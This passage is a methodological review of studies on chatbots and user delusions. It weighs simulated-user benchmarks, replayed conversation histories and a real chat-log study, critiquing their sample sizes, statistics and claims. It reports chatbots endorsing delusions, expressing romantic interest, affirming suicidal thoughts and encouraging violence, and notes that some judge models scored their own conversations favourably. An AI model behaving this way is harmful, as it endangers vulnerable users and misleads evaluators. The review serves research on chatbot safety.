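Other requests concerned the judge. Weilnhammer and colleagues recruited 27 doctors, who gave 491 ratings of single exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's scores, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. They rated 80% of the simulated user's messages as plausible or genuine. The team then changed "clinically informed" to "clinically validated" throughout the paper. The doctors saw only one message and one reply at a time, so they could not judge whether a whole conversation was realistic or whether harm was building up.

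The team also had four of the tested chatbots act as judges. On average, they scored their own conversations 0.9 points lower than the other three judges did, but Grok 4 favoured itself by 1.8 points. In the main study, the judges of whole conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were not among the chatbots tested. According to the *Peer Review File*, the judge of single turns was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the nine chatbots tested and the simulated user. It favoured itself by only 0.2 points.

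#### A test of the loop

A reviewer pointed out that rising scores do not prove a loop, in which the chatbot's replies make the user worse and the user's messages then make the chatbot worse, because a chatbot might get worse whatever the user said. In response, the team made the most useful addition to the study, an experiment on 518 conversations in which a reply had scored at least 7.

In one part, they replaced the user message before that reply with a calmer version. They generated new replies to both the original and the calmer message, which guarded against regression to the mean. The replies to the calmer message were much safer (t = −38.29), but this mainly confirms that an easier prompt gets a better answer.

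In the other part, they replaced the concerning reply itself with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was about 0.7 points less concerning than in the original branch, and the difference was still about 0.4 points five turns later. The tests treat the conversations as independent, although they come from at most 30 profiles. The effect on the next reply (t = −9.33) would probably still be significant after correcting for this.

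This is good evidence that one bad reply makes later ones worse, which few studies of chatbot harm have tested experimentally. It is weaker evidence of a feedback loop through the user, because the safer reply stays in the conversation and the chatbot may be imitating it. The simulated user did become slightly less insistent, by 0.12 points (p = 0.027), but it was instructed to keep pressing, and Weilnhammer and colleagues say that a firm conclusion would need more realistic simulated users. To separate the two explanations, a team could keep the concerning reply in the history and replace only the user's next message with the one that followed the safer reply.

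The published paper describes its results as a minimum level of risk, not a full account of it. It lists the ten-turn limit, the use of the API and the narrow range of simulated users as limitations. The study also included control conversations with psychologically healthy users who had the same six intents. Those users brought everyday problems, such as a difficult email, so the controls differ from the main conversations in subject as well as in the user's vulnerability, unlike the matched conversations in *Lost in Delusion*.

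### Simulated users built from Reddit posts

*AI Psychosis*, the 2026 study that based its simulated users on people's Reddit posts, measures how much delusion-related language the simulated user's messages contain. This measure, called DelusionScore, rose over the conversation for simulated users based on people who had posted such language before, and stayed level or fell for the others.

For a claim about people like these, the unit of analysis is the Reddit user, however many turns each simulation has. Real posting histories give the study more varied users than a team could easily invent. But a language model wrote the messages that DelusionScore rates, and a model asked to imitate someone with delusional beliefs may express them more strongly as the conversation continues, whatever the chatbot says. Running the same simulated users with a chatbot that gives only brief, neutral replies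 would show how much of the rise occurs without the tested chatbot's replies.

### The three benchmarks compared

| | Au Yeung and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 8, available by September 2025 | ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, on the website and through the API, October 2025 | 9, released May 2024 to September 2025 |
| Scenarios | 8 pairs of scripts | 14 opening messages | 30 profiles with one prompt each |
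| Runs per scenario and model | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations | 128 | 56 | 810 |
| Replies | 1,536 | 1,120 | 6,367 |
| Sample size in the main tests | 64 differences | 14 conversations per condition | 810 conversations, or about 8,100 rows for change over turns |
| Best-supported finding | Implicit scripts draw more confirmation of delusions | ChatGPT-4o behaved worse than ChatGPT-5 on the website, and worse through the API than on the website | The nine chatbots differ, and one safer reply improves later ones |
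| Claim that goes further than the design | Longer conversations would be more harmful | Safety benchmarking is nearly useless | Harm builds up through a loop between user and chatbot |

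## Published studies that replay histories or analyse real chat logs

A study that starts from existing transcripts can score thousands of replies without new conversations, but the number of transcripts, or of people who supplied them, limits its sample. Three studies of chatbots and delusions work this way. One replays a single invented conversation, and the other two use the same collection of real logs, from at most 19 people. Companies have since replaced the models involved, so the designs again matter more than the scores.

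### Nicholls and colleagues: one history at three depths

Nicholls and colleagues wrote 16 test messages, each testing for a different way a model could fail a vulnerable user, such as by helping him hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. They sent 12 of these to all five models after 0, 50 and 116 turns of Lee's conversation. The other four made sense only after the whole conversation, so they sent those only after turn 116. With one reply per combination, this gave 200 replies (5 × 3 × 12 + 5 × 4). They collected all of them on 16 December 2025, so a model update is unlikely to have affected only some conditions.

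Human raters scored 195 of the replies for ten behaviours, each from 0 to 3. Four of these, such as accepting the delusion as true, make up a risk score, and four others, such as challenging the delusion, make up a safety score. Where three raters scored the same replies, they agreed well (intraclass correlation 0.86). The raters did not know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much of the conversation came before it, which could have influenced the comparison between depths.

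| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of history on risk | Effect of history on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | p = 0.052 | p = 0.141 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | rises, p = 0.013 | p = 0.121 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | rises, p < 0.001 | falls, p = 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | p = 0.497 | rises, p = 0.007 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | falls, p = 0.010 | rises, p < 0.001 |

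#### The split between the models

The main analysis uses Friedman tests with the 12 shared messages as the subjects. Each test ranks the five models from least to most risky on each message, then checks whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance. The sample size is therefore 12 rather than 180, which is right for a claim about messages like these.

The models fall into two groups, and the evidence for this is stronger than the published p-values suggest. The published differences between average ranks imply that GPT-5.2 Instant had an average risk rank of 1.33 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 1.67. These add up to 3, the lowest possible total for two models, so these two must have had the two lowest risk scores on all 12 messages. The safety ranks show the same perfect separation. A sign-flip test between either of these models and any of the other three would give p = 2/4,096,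 or 0.0005, which would rise to 0.005 after correcting for all ten pairs of models. The published corrected p-values for comparisons between the two groups are as high as 0.045.

With no history at all, GPT-4o's average safety score was 0.71, compared with 1.71 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 1.96 for Claude Opus 4.5, so the split doesn't depend entirely on Lee's conversation either.

No differences within either group were significant, but with 12 messages the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the models fall into two groups than that the models within each group are alike.

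#### Whether the history changed the models differently

The study's main finding is that the same conversation made some models riskier and others safer. Nicholls and colleagues tested the effect of history separately for each model but did not test whether the effects differed between models. This is usually a mistake, but it matters little for pairs of models whose effects were both significant and in opposite directions.

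GPT-4o's safety score was significantly lower with the full history than with no history, while GPT-5.2 Instant's was significantly higher. These results support the conclusion that history affected the two models differently. If one estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero and another is at least 1.96 below, their difference is also at least 1.96 of its own standard errors from zero. This is true whether or not the estimates are correlated, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors. The argument is only approximate for rank tests.

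The risk result for Grok is inconclusive (p = 0.052), so history may or may not have made it worse. Nicholls and colleagues attribute Grok's failures more to the wording of particular messages than to accumulated context. However, they did not test whether Grok's change differed from Gemini's, and Grok already scored 1.65 without any history, so its score had less room to rise.

The sign-flip test for differences in drift, described earlier, would test this directly, with the 12 messages in place of scenarios. The team has published all its scores, so anyone could run it.

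The table also contains ten tests, and only three effects remain significant after a Bonferroni correction: GPT-4o's higher risk, its lower safety and GPT-5.2 Instant's higher safety. Claude's improvement and Gemini's deterioration are therefore less certain than they look.

The published averages probably misstate the size of some changes, because the full-history averages seem to include three of the extra messages. For example, Claude's average warmth score at full depth is 2.80, which is possible with fifteen whole-number scores (42/15) but not with twelve. The reported rise in GPT-4o's risk from 0.77 to 2.12 is therefore partly a comparison between different messages. One of the extra messages, which presents suicide as a kind of graduation, drew some of the worst replies in the study. The significance tests avoid this problem by using only the 12 shared messages.

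#### A sample of one conversation

Every reply at the two greater depths comes after the same conversation, which has one delusion (that reality is a simulation), one researcher's writing style and one chatbot's earlier replies. With more test messages or models, all the replies would still come after this one conversation.

One conversation is enough to show that a short test can miss danger in one model and good behaviour in another, but not to show how accumulated context usually affects these models. Nicholls and colleagues argue that a different delusion might change when and how the same mechanisms appear but probably wouldn't eliminate them. That is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

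They also accept that length alone cannot explain the effects, and expect that an equally long but ordinary conversation would not do the same harm. Testing this with a neutral history would have taken 60 more replies, one for each pairing of model and shared message. A neutral history would also have helped with a problem in the no-history condition, where some messages refer to a relationship missing from the model's context, such as one that begins by "looking back at our first few interactions".

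One reply per combination is sensible for averages over 12 messages, but it makes individual replies weak evidence. The team generated five more replies for each of two combinations. Claude's five took the same stance as its original reply. Four of Grok's five affirmed the user's suicidal thoughts, and one hedged. Even if all six replies take the same stance, the model could still take a different one up to 39% of the time.

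The wording of a message can also affect the model's reply. When the test message declared love for the chatbot, Grok replied that it had no feelings. When the researchers reworded the message to call the chatbot "Anima" and mention shared discoveries, Grok declared its love in return. A single message is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles romance or any other type of failure.

The same number of replies could have supported a broader claim if each of the 12 shared messages had followed a different conversation, because the sample would then have included 12 conversations as well as 12 messages. Writing 12 conversations of 116 turns would be a lot of work, but even four would give some idea of whether the effects have the same direction in each.

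### DelusionEval: 677 extracts from 18 people

*DelusionEval* tests for 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. Moore and colleagues chose up to 50 extracts for each behaviour, 677 in total. Some extracts are used for more than one behaviour, so 589 are distinct. Each model replies once to every user message in an extract, producing about 6,000 replies per model. GPT-5.1 judges whether each reply shows the behaviour.

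The extracts come from 18 people, and the person is the right unit of analysis for a claim about users. The team calculated its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap over people and their conversations. It also repeated the 17 model comparisons it highlights in the text, leaving out one person at a time, and none changed direction.

Some of these comparisons are convincing. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours 34.7 percentage points more often than GPT-5.4, with an interval from 27.7 to 41.6. Sixteen people contributed to that comparison, and leaving out any one of them gives a difference between 33.3 and 36.1 points. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose extracts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, and that chatbot was usually GPT-4o.

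#### Harm behaviours from four to six people

The evidence is much thinner for some of the behaviours that matter most:

| Behaviour of the chatbot | Extracts | People |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses a delusion | 50 | 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 50 | 6 |
| Discourages self-harm | 40 | 6 |
| Facilitates self-harm | 21 | 5 |
| Facilitates violence | 28 | 4 |
| Discourages violence | 20 | 4 |

GPT-4o facilitated harm 6.2 points more often than GPT-5.4, but the interval runs from 0 to 15.2, and leaving out one person reduces the difference to 3.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro facilitated harm 3.3 points more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and leaving out one person halves that difference. Leaving people out tests whether a result depends on one person, but not whether it would hold for people outside the sample.

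Intervals from so few people are also unreliable. If the bootstrap resampled only people, a percentile interval would be about 70% as wide as a t interval with six people, and about half as wide with four. Resampling the conversations as well does not reliably correct this.

#### From 30.0% to 41.1%

The abstract reports that failures to discourage self-harm rise from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model also sees 350 messages from before the extract. The analysis of longer histories covers only GPT-5.4.

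The two percentages come from different sets of extracts. The 30.0% covers the full sample, since GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in the other 70.0% of its replies in the main results. The 41.1% covers only replies with exactly 350 earlier messages available, which excludes extracts from near the start of a conversation and may exclude some of the six people entirely.

Keeping only extracts from deep in long conversations could raise the failure rate even if the extra messages had no effect. Suppose half the replies come from deep in long conversations, where the model fails 40% of the time, and half come from earlier points, where it fails 20% of the time. The failure rate is 30% for the full sample but 40% for the deep extracts alone, before any messages are added.

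In an appendix, the researchers address this problem for two outcomes, discouraging violence and the delusional behaviours as a group, by repeating the analysis with a constant set of extracts and charting the results. They do not repeat it for self-harm, so the headline figure lacks its most important check. This check would require no new replies, because the researchers already have GPT-5.4's replies to the deep extracts without the extra messages and could report the failure rate for those alone.

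Moore and colleagues also fitted a regression to the results for different depths. They estimate that every 100 extra messages add about 6 points to the rate of relationship behaviours, such as romantic interest, and 4 points to the rate of delusional ones, and lower the rate of discouraging harm by about 4 points. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm. The regression adjusts for how often the chatbot's earlier replies showed the same behaviour, but it has no term for the person or the extract, so the changing sample can still affect the estimates. Giving every extract its own intercept would compare each one with itself at different depths.

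The way the team chose extracts may have the opposite effect. They preferred extracts that made sense without the earlier conversation, and adding that conversation may make less difference to these than to others.

The 30.0% appears to be a share of all GPT-5.4's scored replies, so it is not the share of crises that the model handled badly. The abstract describes it as the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when the user expresses suicidal thoughts, but the percentages in the results imply about 350 scored replies, one for every user message in the 40 extracts. The researchers had confirmed only 69 user messages expressing such thoughts in the whole collection of logs. Extracts can overlap, so one message may count more than once, but many of the 350 replies probably answer something else. A chatbot that firmly discouraged self-harm and then talked about dinner two messages later would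 fail on the later reply.

#### Why GPT-4o did better the second time

Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o behaved much better when the team ran it again on the same extracts:

| Behaviours | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |

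Part of the drop is probably regression to the mean, because the researchers selected extracts for bad replies. They started with the 10% of extracts in which a behaviour was most frequent, loosened that threshold for rare behaviours, and kept the extracts that clearly showed the behaviour.

The original chatbot may also have differed from the one in the rerun, which used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The original could have used a system prompt, a memory of other conversations or a different version of GPT-4o. About a quarter of the original transcripts came from unidentified models.

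In the paper, Moore and colleagues mention both explanations and suggest that the test may underestimate how often real chatbots behave this way. That follows only if differences in deployment account for part of the drop, which these data cannot show. They seem to put it better in their online summary, where they say that a drop is expected because of the selection and that deployment may explain the rest.

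The results for protective behaviours weakly suggest that selection does not fully explain the differences between the rerun GPT-4o and the original chatbot. The team chose extracts for discouraging self-harm in the same way, so selection alone should have made the rerun model discourage it less often. Instead, it did so slightly more often, in 30.0% of replies compared with 28.0%. But the rate of discouraging violence fell from 19.1% to 7.2%, as expected from selection. One result is based on six people and the other on four, so this is weak evidence either way.

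Rerunning GPT-4o on random extracts from the same logs would distinguish between the explanations. These extracts would not be unusually bad, so any remaining gap would have to come from differences between the original chatbot and the replay.

Until then, the rerun is a better baseline than the original transcripts for judging newer models. GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviours is 70.6 points lower than the rate in the original transcripts, but only 34.7 points lower than the rate in the GPT-4o rerun. Rerunning GPT-4o therefore produces about half of the apparent improvement by itself.

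### The chat-log study: 391,562 messages from 19 users

*DelusionEval* grew out of an earlier study of the logs, which hold 4,761 conversations between 19 people and their chatbots. In that study, Moore and colleagues had a language model label every message for 28 behaviours of users and chatbots, and they generated no new replies.

#### How far a few users dominate

One person sent 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the two heaviest users together sent 48%. The five lightest users together sent less than 1%. If behaviour varied mainly between people, an average over all messages would be about as precise as an average over six or seven equally active users.

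The researchers avoided this problem in their main estimates by calculating each behaviour's rate separately for every user and averaging the 19 rates. They based the confidence interval on how much those rates varied. The choice of method matters for some behaviours. Chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages when every user counts equally. Pooling the messages would give roughly 23%, assuming that chatbots wrote about half of all messages, because some heavy users had highly romantic conversations. For praise and encouragement, the two methods give similar results, 65% and about 69%.

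The paper's text often incorrectly describes these user averages as shares of "all chatbot messages". The averages are still the better figures for a claim about users.

Some of the more striking results are partly due to how the team chose its participants. For instance, all 19 logs contain delusional content because the researchers excluded logs without it. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show whether chatbots flattered these users more than they flatter other users. Moore and colleagues say their labels describe what happened to the participants and can't be used to identify delusional conversations in general.

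#### Responses to suicidal and violent messages

The figures on crises are based on much less data. Two researchers read every user message that the language model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones. Only three users sent more than four of the suicidal messages, and only two sent more than four of the violent ones.

After a suicidal message, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After a violent message, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%, according to the paper's chart and Moore and colleagues' online summary. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, apparently confusing it with the figure for discouragement.

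The confidence intervals for these percentages treat every crisis message as an independent trial, even when one person sent several on the same day, so they are too narrow for any claim about users.

The labels for the chatbot's replies are also less reliable than those for the users' messages. In a validation sample, most human raters agreed with the language model's label for only three of the ten replies it had marked as facilitating violence, and for three of ten for self-harm. The labels may be more accurate for replies that directly follow a violent message, but the researchers did not check all of those by hand. The individual transcripts are still alarming, and one confirmed case is enough to show that a chatbot has encouraged violence, but the claim that this happens a third of the time is much less certain.

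#### Romance and long conversations

Moore and colleagues report that the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user had done so. According to the chart's caption, this figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of probabilities when an event is common. For instance, a rise from 30% to 76% multiplies the odds by 7.4 but the probability by only 2.5.

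The comparison is also with all messages from all users. A romantic roleplay will have many romantic messages on both sides, so they will often occur close together even if neither side is responding to the other's latest message. Biswas and Lin found much the same in their logs, where most of the link between successive turns reflected differences between whole conversations.

The study found that after a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation tends to be more than twice as long as after other messages. This estimate comes from a regression on individual messages, with the logarithm of the number of messages remaining as the outcome and whether the current message is romantic as the predictor. The regression adjusts for the message's position as a fraction of the conversation's total length.

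That adjustment changes what the regression measures. The number of messages remaining is the conversation's total length multiplied by the fraction still to come, so among messages the same fraction of the way through their conversations, those with more messages remaining are in longer conversations. The regression therefore shows that romantic messages tend to occur in longer conversations, not that conversations go on for longer after a romantic message.

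Suppose one user has romantic conversations of 400 messages and another has work conversations of 20. Halfway through, the first user has 200 messages left and the second has 10. In the regression, romantic messages would be followed by 20 times as many further messages, even if romance had never prolonged a conversation.

Several explanations would fit the real result:

- Romantic replies may keep people talking.
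- Long conversations may give romance more time to develop.
- People who are lonely may both talk for longer and become more attached.

The standard errors are clustered by user, which is the right level, but 19 clusters are few for this method, especially when one contains 31% of the messages. Even accurate standard errors would not show which explanation is correct.

According to the abstract, romance could either promote heavy use or result from it. The conclusion makes the stronger claim that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations".

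A better analysis of the same logs would take every conversation that reached, say, its twentieth message. For each user, it would compare how much longer conversations lasted with and without a romantic message in those first 20. This would remove stable differences between users and give every conversation the same number of messages in which to qualify as romantic. It could not rule out that people write romantic messages on days when they already intend to talk for hours. A company could test that directly by preventing its chatbot from expressing romantic interest to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing the length of their conversations with other users'.
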